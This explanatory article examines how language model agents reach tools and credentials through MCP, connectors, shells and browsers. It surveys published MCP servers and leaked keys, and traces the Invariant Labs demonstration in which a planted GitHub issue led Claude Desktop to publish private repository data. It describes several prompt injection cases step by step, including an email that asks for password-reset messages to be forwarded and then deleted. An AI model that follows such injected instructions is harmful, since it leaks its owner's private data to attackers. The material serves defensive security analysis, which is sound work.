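# Security of the tool interfaces used by language model agents, and the sensitive data they expose

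## How a language model agent reaches outside tools and data

A large language model takes in text and produces text, and has no mailbox, password or network connection of its own. A language model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. It sends the model a task, reads the output, carries out any action specified there in an agreed format, and returns the result to the model for another round. Agents use this loop to read email, search company files, query databases and browse the web.

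The application that runs the loop is the host. A tool is a function the model can request by name, such as "read file" or "send email". A credential is a password, key or token that proves to an outside service that a request is allowed, and its scope is the set of data and actions it permits. The context is all the text in the model's input at one time. How much sensitive data an agent can obtain and pass on depends largely on whose credential the host uses, how wide its scope is, which tools share a session, and where the results can go.

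### One tool call, step by step

When a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's unread mail, the host sends the model the request and a list of available tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, this list goes into the system message, which holds the standing instructions in the model's context. The model therefore reads tool descriptions like any other text, and a hostile author can plant instructions in them, an attack called tool poisoning.

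The model can now answer directly or request a tool. If it requests one, it writes the tool's name and a set of arguments, and the host's software wraps these in whatever format the tool's provider expects. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, a request to search a mailbox could look like this, leaving out some routine metadata:

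```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_mail",
    "arguments": { "query": "unread since midnight", "limit": 20 }
  }
}
```

The model's request contains no password. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The host reads the request, may check it against a policy or show it to the user, and then runs the tool's code. That code attaches the stored credential and contacts the mail service. The service validates the credential and returns the messages as it would to the user's ordinary mail program. The model receives the tool's schema and result but never its code, so a well-built tool keeps the credential out of the model's context.

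The host then adds the messages to the context and calls the model again. In the loop that Anthropic describes, each new request contains the original messages, the model's earlier output and the tool results. This loop continues until the model stops requesting tools. A sentence from an email that the agent opened in the first round can therefore still be in the context in the tenth. The output of one tool can also become the input of any other.

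Some tool calls bypass the developer's code. Anthropic runs its web search, page fetching and code execution tools on its own servers, often several times in a row. Developers usually find out what ran only afterwards, so they normally cannot approve each call before it happens.

### From ChatGPT plugins to a shared protocol

OpenAI brought this arrangement to a wide public with ChatGPT plugins. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023) reported the launch on 23 March 2023. The first plugins connected the chatbot to services such as Expedia, Slack and Zapier. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, already listed fraudulent email and prompt injection among the dangers its testers had found. Function calling followed on 13 June. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company had trained two models to write arguments for any function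 a developer described, so that "Email Anya" could become a call to a send_email function. However, vendors had their own formats, and developers often had to build a separate connector for each data source. Anthropic's launch announcement of November 2024, *Model Context Protocol*, offered one protocol to replace these "fragmented integrations". OpenAI adopted it four months later, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) reported. By December 2025 the adopters included Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), which also announced the protocol's transfer to a fund under the Linux Foundation. When the maintainers released a major revision in July 2026, the main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion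 times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). A guidance paper published that May by the US National Security Agency, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), said the protocol's spread "has outpaced the development of its security model".

### Host, client and server in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work among three components. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools and data. A client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to exactly one server. MCP's *Architecture overview* gives the example of a programmer who connects Visual Studio Code to the error-tracking service Sentry and then to a server for local files. The editor creates a separate client for each connection. The host fetches the tool list from each server and merges the lists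 into a single registry for the model.

A server may be local or remote, which affects whose identity it presents to an outside service. A local server runs as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with the host directly. Unless confined, it can access the same files as the account that started it. If it contacts an outside service, it typically uses a key from its configuration, and the service treats the request as coming from the key's owner.

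A request made through a remote server can involve two identities. The host connects to the server over HTTP, usually with a token or key that identifies its holder. The server may then connect to another service, such as a database or mail system, which identifies the caller only by the credential that the server presents. That credential may be a token granted by the user, which identifies the user, or it may belong to a single account held by the server's operator. With a single account, the other service cannot tell users apart, and only the server's own code keeps their data separate. The protocol's documentation recommends OAuth, a standard that lets users give one program access to their account on another service without sharing the password. But authorization is optional in MCP, and NSA found that many implementations omit authentication altogether.

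Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the full history and enforces these boundaries. This separates the connections, but results from all servers still enter the same context, and the model can copy a passage from one server into a call to another. Only the host can stop that, and the protocol lets the host decide how to manage the context.

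The main check that the specification proposes is human review. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call and that hosts show users the inputs before sending them, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration" (exfiltration means moving data out to someone who should not have it). NSA notes that a server the user has already approved can often change its capabilities or data access without triggering a new approval prompt.

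### Connectors, shells and browsers

Agents also reach outside tools and data through three other common interfaces. The first is the built-in connector, a link to a mail, storage or chat service that the assistant's own vendor provides. The user approves access on a consent screen, and the vendor keeps the resulting token. The outside service identifies the user's account and normally also records which vendor's application is acting for it. Built-in connectors differ from MCP partly in how the connection is presented to the user, since the connectors in Claude's directory run on MCP.

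A shell is a tool that accepts typed commands for the operating system. Through it, an agent can use any program on the machine and any key or login file that its account can read, rather than choosing from a short list of permitted operations. An outside service treats a request as coming from the owner of the credential the command used. That credential may be the programmer's personal cloud login on a laptop, or a machine account with rights over production data on a server. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a Python interpreter in 2023, it blocked internet access for similar reasons, accepting that this would make the tool less useful.

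When an agent uses a browser, its identity to a website depends on the browser's cookies. In a fresh browser with no logins, the agent appears as an anonymous visitor or a bot that identifies itself. OpenAI's 2023 browsing plugin, for example, identified itself as ChatGPT-User and could send only GET requests, which fetch pages and do not submit forms. In a browser where the user has logged in, the site receives the user's session cookie and treats the agent as the user. The site may be unable to detect that a model chose the click. The agent's access is also unusually wide, because a session cookie generally gives access to everything the user can see and do on the site.

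### What a mail-summarising agent can reach

An agent might summarize its owner's unread mail every morning. The host holds a token for the mailbox, and the owner has also connected a calendar and a tool that fetches web pages. In a normal run, the model requests the unread messages and gets fourteen. One links to a meeting agenda, so the model requests that page, checks the calendar for a clash, and writes an eight-line summary.

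The mail token's scope covers reading every message and sending new ones, because the owner agreed to both on the consent screen. The agent's reach is all the data it can obtain through all its tools and credentials, whether or not the task needs it, so it is wider than any single scope. Here the task needed fourteen messages and one day's appointments, but the agent could obtain the whole calendar and years of mail, including payslips, medical letters and password-reset messages.

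An exit channel is any way for data to leave the session for someone else. Sending mail is the obvious one. The page-fetching tool is another, because a web address can itself carry data to the server that receives the request. Restricting a browser to GET requests, as OpenAI did, therefore narrows the channel without closing it. The summary can become an exit channel too, if the host loads images in it or displays links for the owner to click. (The text of the fourteen messages also goes to the company that runs the model, unless the model runs locally, but the owner has presumably accepted that.)

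Least privilege is the old rule that a program should get only the access its current task needs. For this agent, it would mean a read-only token, no sending tool, and page fetching from a few approved sites or not at all. If the mail service doesn't offer a permission as narrow as "today's unread messages", the tool's own code has to restrict access. A function that takes no arguments and returns today's unread mail gives the model no way to request other messages. OpenAI recommends a similar pattern to improve accuracy. If the application already knows which order a customer means, its code, rather than the model, should supply the order number to the refund tool.

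The restricted agent cannot answer "when did I last write to the landlord?" or send the reply. Users want it to do both, which is a good part of why real agents have wide scopes.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Suppose a fifteenth message arrives from a stranger and addresses the assistant. In an example from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), the sender of such a message claims that the owner wants all password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. Simon Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" for text, in material the agent reads, that the model treats as an instruction.

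The difficulty is that the model receives the owner's request, the tool descriptions and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Hosts label the parts, and developers train models to give more weight to the user's words than to a tool's output. But the labels are also part of the input, so they only influence what the model is likely to write next, and no separate mechanism enforces them. Banning all instructions that come from content would not help either, since a user may reasonably say "do what Anna asks in her email".

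Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but an ordinary language model has no separate input for data. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules.

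Vendors sell filters meant to catch hostile text, but Willison is suspicious of them because, he says, stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. If a filter stops each attempt with probability 0.95, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends twenty messages gets at least one past it with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sending email costs almost nothing, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better than this. A message that passes the filter still works only if the model follows it. Willison says there is a "very good chance" of that but gives no measured rate, and he wrote in June 2025, so his estimate may be too pessimistic for current models. But in May 2026 the NSA still counted instructions hidden in tool outputs among the systemic threats to MCP. OpenAI had warned of such instructions in June 2023, and advised developers to take information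 only from trusted tools and to ask the user before any step with real consequences.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Security researchers knew about a version of this problem long before language models. In 1988, the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user without permission to change those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

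The mail agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it holds the owner's authority over the mailbox but acts on a stranger's words. When the agent forwards the password-reset message, the mail service receives a valid token and a request for a permitted action, so every access check passes. Hardy's problem could be fixed cleanly, at least in principle, by making the compiler open the output file with the user's rights instead of its own. This is harder for an agent, because both the owner's and the stranger's words have influenced the model by the time it writes a request, and the request doesn't record whose wish it expresses.

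Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a way to judge an agent without predicting what the model will do. An attacker can steal data when one agent combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally, in other words an exit channel

The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. The mail agent has all three, and a single tool that both reads and sends mail can supply them. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025. He reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exit channel. That works where one company controls the whole set of tools, but MCP encourages users to combine servers from different sources, and then no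 vendor is responsible for the combination. Willison advises users to avoid it altogether.

The test is useful because anyone can apply it to a list of tools, but it is blunt, since many useful agents fail it. It also covers only data theft, and an agent that reads untrusted content and can delete files or change records can do serious harm without an exit channel.

### Three causes of exposure

Sensitive data can leak from an agent even when no hostile text is involved, though prompt injection gets most of the attention. It helps to distinguish three causes because they need different fixes.

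The first is text written by an attacker, such as the stranger's email. Every component works as its makers intended, but the combination of tools and the model's handling of text create a weakness that no single software patch removes. Separating the tools, closing the channels through which data could leave, or having a person approve risky calls helps.

The second is a flaw in the software around the model. NSA cites CVE-2025-49596, a vulnerability in MCP Inspector, which developers use to test servers. The program did not verify its input, so attackers could run their own code remotely without having to mislead a model. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. A server that fails to keep one customer's data separate from another's also has this kind of flaw.

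In the third case, the agent takes or shares more data than its task needs, without any attacker or bug. For example, the owner asks the mail agent to tell a supplier when a delivery should arrive, and the agent's reply quotes an internal thread that includes the highest price the company would pay. The agent's token permits the reply, and it goes to the right recipient. The Model Context Protocol specification warns about this "accidental" exfiltration. Neither a filter for hostile text nor a software patch would catch it, but a narrower tool might prevent it, or the owner might notice it by reading the draft before it is sent.

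The causes can also combine. NSA describes open-source agents that passed on tool arguments without sanitizing them, which let attackers run arbitrary commands through a legitimate interface. If an attacker's text reaches such a tool through an email the model has read, the first cause triggers the second. Least privilege does not prevent any of the three, but it limits what each can expose. It can be difficult to determine afterwards which cause was at fault, because the outside service may have recorded only valid requests from the owner's account, and NSA says many MCP implementations keep minimal logs or none.

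## What public agent tools can read, change and send

The mail agent could read a mailbox, fetch web pages and send messages. Developers have published thousands of MCP servers with similar abilities. Each server describes its tools in ordinary language, so researchers can count how many tools permit each kind of action. These counts measure potential access, because what a particular agent can do also depends on its credentials and its other tools.

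### How Stein sorted 177,436 tools

The broadest count comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools from servers that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Most came from a search of GitHub, a code-sharing website, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark). The rest came from a registry called Smithery. The search produced 73,338 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, rejected entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, and further filtering left 19,388 servers.

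The same model sorted every tool by its direct effect. Perception tools read data, for example from an internal database or a web search. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and planning aids, process information. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing files, sending email, running code or moving money. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each sorted 100 tools by hand, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

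Half of the published tools only read data, and 36% take actions. But action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. The early growth came from tools for particular software packages, and the later growth mostly from tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

Stein calls tools of this last kind general-purpose, because they work in an environment that isn't narrowed down in advance. Their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act. Perception tools stayed narrow, and 95% of their downloads went to tools confined to one data source or service. A narrow tool's description shows roughly what data it can reach, as with a tool that looks up concert tickets. But the reach of a browser tool or a shell depends on the user's logins and account,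 so two people who install the same package can expose very different data.

General-purpose tools are also harder to control with a list of permitted tools. Blocking a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a predictable effect, but a browser tool may download malware as well as the files a task needs. The host therefore has to assess each call or ask the user, and Stein expects that review to become arduous as general-purpose tools spread. The number of public servers able to execute payments also rose, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

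The three classes do not reliably separate tools that can leak data from tools that cannot. A page-fetching tool counts as perception, although the web address it requests can carry data out of the session. Editing a local file counts as action but sends no data out. The 65% is therefore not the share of downloads that went to tools able to send data out.

### What a download does and does not count

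Download records existed for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, those in the standard JavaScript and Python package registries. The records count installations, not tool calls. A programmer who sets up a new virtual machine for every job can generate many downloads in a week, while a company that installs a server once and uses it all year may generate one. The records also omit ready-made connectors in products such as Claude and servers that run remotely. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than those in routine production.

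Two assumptions also affect the trend. The study counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading and nine for editing, each installation adds nine action uses, even if the agent only reads. The study also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, so the rise from 27% to 65% reflects changes in which servers people installed and does not capture changes in the tools each server offered.

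Smithery's usage counts, which include remote servers, provide a partial check on the download data. Software and IT tools made up about 80% of uses on Smithery, against 90% of downloads, so the download data overrepresents programmers. The shift towards action is large enough that its direction is probably right, but the exact percentages are a poor guide to what office workers' agents do with company mail.

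### Three roles in a chain

A census by Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, comes closer to the question of leaks. The team, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and looked for three roles that a tool can play when an attacker steals data through an agent:

- An ingestion tool brings in outside text that an attacker could have written, such as a web page or a social media post.
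- A private-data tool reads local files, messages or other data belonging to the user.
- A sending tool can pass arbitrary text to someone outside, by email or by posting it online.

These are the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, applied to individual tools.

Zhao and colleagues collected servers from two public directories and one curated list, and kept those that a single standard command can install and start. Their software connected to each server and requested its tool list, which is more reliable than reading the project's documentation. A language model assigned roles to the tools based on their descriptions, and three reviewers checked its answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. This step flagged 5,666 tools (46% of the total).

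The team then ran the flagged tools in real host applications such as Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, because a description can overstate what a tool does. Where they could, they planted fake secrets and marked outside text, then checked whether the tool fetched the text, read the secret or sent it on. The tests confirmed the flagged behavior in only 1,062 tools (8.7% of all tools), spread over 370 servers (27.2% of all servers).

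| Role | Confirmed tools | Kind of server where the role was most common |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | 487 | Social media (27.8% of such servers) |
| Private data | 406 | Development and testing (29.1%) |
| Sending | 190 | Communication and email (37.0%) |

(Nineteen tools play more than one role, so the counts add up to more than 1,062.)

The 8.7% is probably too low. About 30% of the servers required an account that the researchers could not easily get, for instance because registration required a credit card or a company login. Others needed a database or desktop program that was hard to set up, and some failed to run. Such servers often connect to business systems, which hold much of the sensitive data. The 46% is too high because it includes tools with misleading descriptions. The true share is between the two, and the census data are not enough to narrow the range further.

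Only two tools could play all three roles. One of them runs commands, and a command line can fetch a page, read a file and upload it. Only two servers covered all three roles, so checking servers one at a time would pass nearly all of them, although many become dangerous once a user connects several to the same host.

### How chains multiply

A host with three ingestion tools, four private-data tools and two sending tools has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible attack chains. In each chain, an attacker's text enters through an ingestion tool and makes the agent read data with a private-data tool and send it out with a sending tool. If the user adds one more sending tool, the number of chains becomes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36.

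The new tool adds 12 chains because it combines with every existing pair of tools from the other two roles. Another private-data tool would have added only 3 × 2 = 6. A general command tool can fill all three roles, so adding one to the original host gives 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 chains. Removing two of the four private-data tools leaves 12 chains, but removing both sending tools leaves none, which is why vendors tend to fix such attacks by blocking the channel that sends data out.

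The number of chains shows how many routes exist, not how likely an attack is to succeed, and some routes are far easier to exploit than others. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools and attacked each one ten times in Cursor, with automatic execution switched on so that no user had to approve a call. Nine of the ten chains leaked the data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded.

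The most vulnerable chain, with eight successes, combined a web fetcher, a file reader and a Gmail sender, tools that an office assistant could plausibly have. Another chain, which leaked three times, drew all its tools from a single Microsoft 365 server that reads and sends mail. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a project-planning board and a tool for naming folders in a record collection. According to the researchers, it failed because the model had no natural reason to go from one of these tools to the next.

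The choice of model made an even bigger difference. In another test of one chain across several host applications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, while most attempts against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded. All four models date from 2025 and have newer successors, so the success rates are already out of date, but the count of tools and roles does not depend on the model. Human approval would also have stopped some of the attacks, but Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let their agent run without approving each step.

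### Why Pynt's 92% does not hold up

Pynt (2025), a company that sells security software for application interfaces and agents, examined 281 popular MCP setups. It found that 72% exposed a sensitive capability, such as file operations or access to a cloud service, and 13% accepted input from untrusted sources. Nine per cent did both, which Pynt labelled high risk. In a much-repeated estimate, Pynt's *State of MCP Security* puts the risk of combining servers at 36% for two, 52% for three and 92% for ten.

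*MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Pynt researcher Golan Yosef did not disclose the formula behind these estimates. Two obvious methods fail to reproduce them. One assumes that each server independently carries a 9% risk, so the chance that at least one of ten is high risk would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. But that ignores the danger Pynt has in mind, in which one server takes in hostile text and another has the sensitive capability.

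We can calculate this second case from the published shares for servers picked at random. Of all servers, 87% take no untrusted input, 28% have no sensitive capability, and 24% have neither. The chance that *n* servers together have both properties is therefore 1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ.

| Number of servers | Pynt's figure | Independent 9% risks | Random picks, properties combined |
|---|---|---|---|
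| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | over 70% | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% |

Choosing servers at random cannot produce the 92% figure, because a high-risk set must contain at least one server that takes untrusted input, and only 75% of random sets of ten servers include one. Pynt's numbers could still be right for real setups if users tend to combine servers in risky ways, but nobody can check this without the method, so the 92% is best left out of any risk assessment.

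The census gives a lower number, partly because its definition is stricter. Ten servers picked at random from its 1,360 would cover all three confirmed roles about 21% of the time. But real users do not pick at random. Someone who wants an assistant that researches a customer, checks the files and writes the email needs one tool of each kind, so that person's host almost certainly contains a complete chain. Neither average is much use for judging a particular agent, but going through its tool list takes only a few minutes.

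### Where the keys are kept

Most of these tools need a credential for the service behind them. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) estimates how many need one and which types they use. Skverer works at Astrix, which sells software for managing the credentials that agents and other programs use. The research team downloaded the introductory documentation of 5,205 server projects on GitHub and used a language model to extract how each one handles credentials.

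About 88% of the servers needed a credential. 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, which stay valid for a long time and are rarely replaced by their owners. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue short-lived credentials with a narrow scope. For another 26%, the model could not identify the credential type, and Skverer acknowledges that it probably misclassified some servers on whether they need a credential. OAuth use is low partly because many of the services that users want to connect do not support it, as Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out.

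Static keys usually sit in a plain text file. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser collected the source code of 19,402 servers for the security company Trend Micro and found that 9,294 of them (48%) recommend a ".env" file, a list of settings that a program loads when it starts. The usual alternative was to write the key directly into the host's configuration file. Either way, the keys for every service the agent uses tend to end up in one file.

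The way credentials are stored therefore affects what an agent can access. An agent with a file-reading tool may be able to open the file that holds the keys for its other tools, in which case keeping those keys separate from the model no longer protects them. In the main example from Zhao and colleagues, hostile text in a social media post gets the agent to read the host's configuration file and email its contents to the attacker. The attacker can then use the accounts without the agent for as long as the keys remain valid.

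Developers also publish such files by accident. GitGuardian, which sells a service that scans for passwords and keys, reports its scans of public GitHub projects in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). In 2025 it found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (8.8%) still worked when tested. According to the accompanying web page, *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, the most common working secrets were Google keys (19.2%), followed by connection strings for PostgreSQL databases (14%). A connection string contains a database's address, user name and password, so roughly 300 databases may have been open to anyone who found the right file and could reach the address.

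GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides. Guides for popular servers show the key in a file that developers then upload with the rest of their code, and examples for PostgreSQL include the complete connection string. The key works until someone revokes it, even if the developer later deletes the file. More than 64% of the leaked secrets of all kinds that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

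The evidence behind these surveys varies in strength. GitGuardian tested whether the keys worked, while Astrix's figures rest on a model's reading of documentation. All three companies sell a remedy for the problem they measured, but Astrix and Trend Micro also each describe a free one, a small program that takes the key from an encrypted store and passes it to the server at startup. This keeps the key out of plain text files but, as Skverer acknowledges, doesn't limit what the key can access or how long it lasts.

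### Servers that anyone can use

A server can also expose data without revealing the password that protects it. Suppose a company connects an MCP server to its customer database, stores the database password on the server, and makes the server reachable from the internet without a login. Anyone who finds the address can call the tools without a stolen credential or prompt injection, because the server supplies the password itself.

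*MCP Security*, which Trend Micro published under the name TrendAI, reports 492 servers on the internet that required no authentication and did not encrypt their traffic. Together they offered 1,402 tools, more than 90% of which gave direct read access to the data source behind them. About 74% of the servers ran on large cloud platforms such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. At least eight had tools to list, create, change and delete cloud resources. Trend Micro promotes its own cloud monitoring products in the same article.

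TrendAI does not say how many servers it examined, so the 492 cannot be turned into a rate. Direct read access also does not mean that the data was sensitive. Some operators deliberately offer public documentation or weather data without a login, and the article does not separate these from exposed customer records. It does report that some open servers gave access to databases, finance systems and developer tools, which few operators would mean to share.

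Live servers are hard to count because they have no fixed network port and no common register. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), researchers took candidates from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and kept those that gave a valid reply. *Exposed by Design* (2026) used eleven kinds of source, including code repositories, MCP directories and public logs of website certificates, and confirmed 640 live servers in July 2026. This is far fewer than the 19,388 published projects in Stein's study, but many of those projects run only on their users' own machines, and an outside search cannot find servers inside company networks. *Exposed by Design* also warns that samples from repositories give biased estimates of real exposure, which applies to the Astrix survey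 and to Trend Micro's 48%.

TrendAI notes that when an open server uses one stored password for every visitor, the database logs an intruder's queries under the server's own trusted account. The company advises keeping such servers off the public internet where possible. Otherwise, it recommends having each user present a personal token, so that the data source can apply that user's permissions and record who made each query.

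## How GitHub's server exposed private repositories

Giving each user a personal token, as TrendAI recommends, stops strangers from using a server's stored password, but a stranger's text can still steer the user's own agent, which holds the personal token. A well-known case involves GitHub, where programmers keep code in repositories (project folders that record every change). Anyone can read a public repository, but only people the owner has admitted can read a private one. GitHub publishes its own MCP server, which lets agents search and edit repositories and take part in the discussions around them.

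### From a public issue to a public pull request

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed how an agent connected to this server could publish its owner's private data. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, researchers at the security company, set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories containing personal information. They connected the server to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model.

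Any GitHub user can file an issue, meaning a bug report or request, on a public repository. The researchers filed one containing a prompt injection disguised as a suggestion to give the game's author more credit. The account's owner then asked the agent to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, followed its instructions to access the private repositories, and put what it found there into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a repository's files. Anyone can read a pull request on a public project, even before the owner accepts it. This one contained the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

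The same credential gave the server access to both the private and public repositories. Under GitHub's instructions from July 2025, the user places a personal access token in the server's configuration. Invariant Labs does not give the token's exact scope, but the result shows that it could read several private repositories and write to a public one. GitHub's older "classic" tokens allow this kind of access through their main permission, "repo", which covers reading and writing in every repository the account can open.

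The table breaks the attack into calls. The tool names come from the server's June 2026 documentation, GitHub (2026).

| What the agent did | Tool for this step | Why GitHub allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the planted issue | issue_read | Anyone may read issues on a public repository |
| Read files in private repositories | get_file_contents | The owner may read the owner's own files |
| Saved the text in the public repository | push_files | The owner may change the owner's own project |
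| Opened the pull request | create_pull_request | The owner may propose changes there |

GitHub checks each request separately for whether the account has permission to take that action in that repository. Every request here passed. Two of the agent's calls, taken together, broke the rule that private text should not end up in a public place. The request that delivered the file contained a valid token and some ordinary text, but no record of where the text came from.

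Invariant Labs, which demonstrated the attack, calls the problem architectural, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise found that the demonstration used no bug in the server, which works on the user's account. Willison noted in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this server supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta on its own.

Invariant Labs, which sells tools to defend against this kind of attack, reports one successful run and no success rate. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how often such an attack would work, but one run is enough to show what the permissions allowed.

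### Three tokens for the same task

Suppose the owner asks the agent to read the game's open issues and fix one simple bug. The access granted by the agent's token determines how much a malicious issue can expose.

| Token | Private data within reach | Harm still possible | Work that becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole account, read and write | Every private repository the owner can open | Publishing private files, or changing code in any project | Nothing the server supports |
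| Game repository only, read and write | At most the game's own non-public records, such as security alerts | Bad code or unwanted comments in the game | Anything that involves another repository, such as checking a private library the game uses |
| Whole account, read-only | Every private repository the owner can open | Private text leaving by some route other than GitHub's writing tools | Saving the fix, answering the reporter, opening a pull request |

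Only the token limited to the single repository protects the private projects regardless of what the model does, and it still lets the agent finish this task. The owner can lose that protection by connecting a second copy of the server with a token for a private repository, because output from both copies enters the same context.

The read-only token blocks the route Invariant Labs used, but private files still enter the agent's context. In October 2025, Dataconomy (2025) reported an attack on Copilot Chat, GitHub's built-in assistant, that did not require a tool with write access. An attacker hid instructions in a pull request. When a developer asked about the pull request, the assistant searched private repositories with that developer's permissions, and the data leaked through image requests.

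Read-only access is also hard to set up with a classic token, because the "repo" permission that lets the token read private code also lets it change that code. GitHub's documentation lists this permission as required for both the tool that reads a file and the tool that pushes files. The server's read-only mode removes the writing tools from the model's list but doesn't change the token's permissions. If the agent also has a shell and can find the token in a configuration file, it can still use the token to change code.

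Fine-grained tokens avoid this problem because the owner chooses which repositories a token can access and sets read and write permissions separately. GitHub already offered these tokens when Invariant Labs ran its test, and one restricted to the game's repository would have prevented the leak.

Invariant Labs proposes a more flexible rule, enforced by software between the host and the server, that limits the agent to one repository per session. The owner can keep a broad token and work on a different project in the next session. The published example checks whether each call names the same repository as the one before. GitHub's code search takes a free-text query instead of a repository name, so the rule would have to block searches or handle them separately. The rule also blocks any task that needs two repositories.

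### What GitHub changed, and what it left on

In July 2025, the server enabled all its groups of tools by default. In August, GitHub (2025) added a check to the version it hosts. The check blocks passwords and keys from being written to public repositories, but GitHub said it would not stop leaks of other data, so a salary or a travel plan would still get through. In October, GitHub (2025) reduced the default to the most-used groups.

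The December changes addressed the problem more directly. GitHub (2025) let users enable individual tools, so someone who needs only two no longer has to load 27. GitHub presented this mainly as a way to save context space, but it also lets cautious users leave out every tool with write access. The server also began stripping invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests by default. This filter would not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, which used an issue written in plain, visible English.

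The same release added lockdown mode, which keeps the agent from reading content written by people who lack permission to change the repository. If the agent tries to open an outsider's issue on a public project, the server returns an error. Invariant Labs had argued that GitHub could not solve the problem with server-side patches alone. That is true of the general problem, but this filter does stop an agent from opening the planted issue. The filter has a serious drawback for a public project, because outsiders write many of the bug reports that its owner wants the agent to read. GitHub lists as affected only the tools that open a particular issue or pull request and its comments, reviews or sub-issues.

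In January, GitHub (2026) made the server hide tools that a classic token has no permission to use. This does little to prevent the exposure, because the same permission covers reading and writing. With a fine-grained token, the server shows the model every tool, and GitHub refuses any call the token doesn't allow. With an OAuth login, the server requests more permissions when a tool needs them.

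By June 2026 the default groups covered the user's own context, repositories, issues, pull requests and users, and included all four tools used in the attack. Read-only mode and lockdown mode were both off by default. A user who installed the server with a classic "repo" token and kept the defaults therefore had the same chain of tools that Invariant Labs had exploited a year earlier, with only the new filter for hidden text added.

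GitHub gives its own cloud agent narrower access by default. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent's MCP connection uses a token with read-only access to the current repository, though the user can replace the token with a broader one. GitHub can set this default because the agent works on a task in one known repository, whereas a general assistant such as Claude Desktop may get a question about any of the owner's projects.

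### The NSA's reading

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA lists the case among real-world MCP security problems. It says the user grants the server "blanket access" to act on their behalf, so tools may read and write across public and private repositories without repository-specific permissions. Focusing on the credential rather than the model is useful because an owner can narrow a token's access today but cannot make a model immune to malicious instructions.

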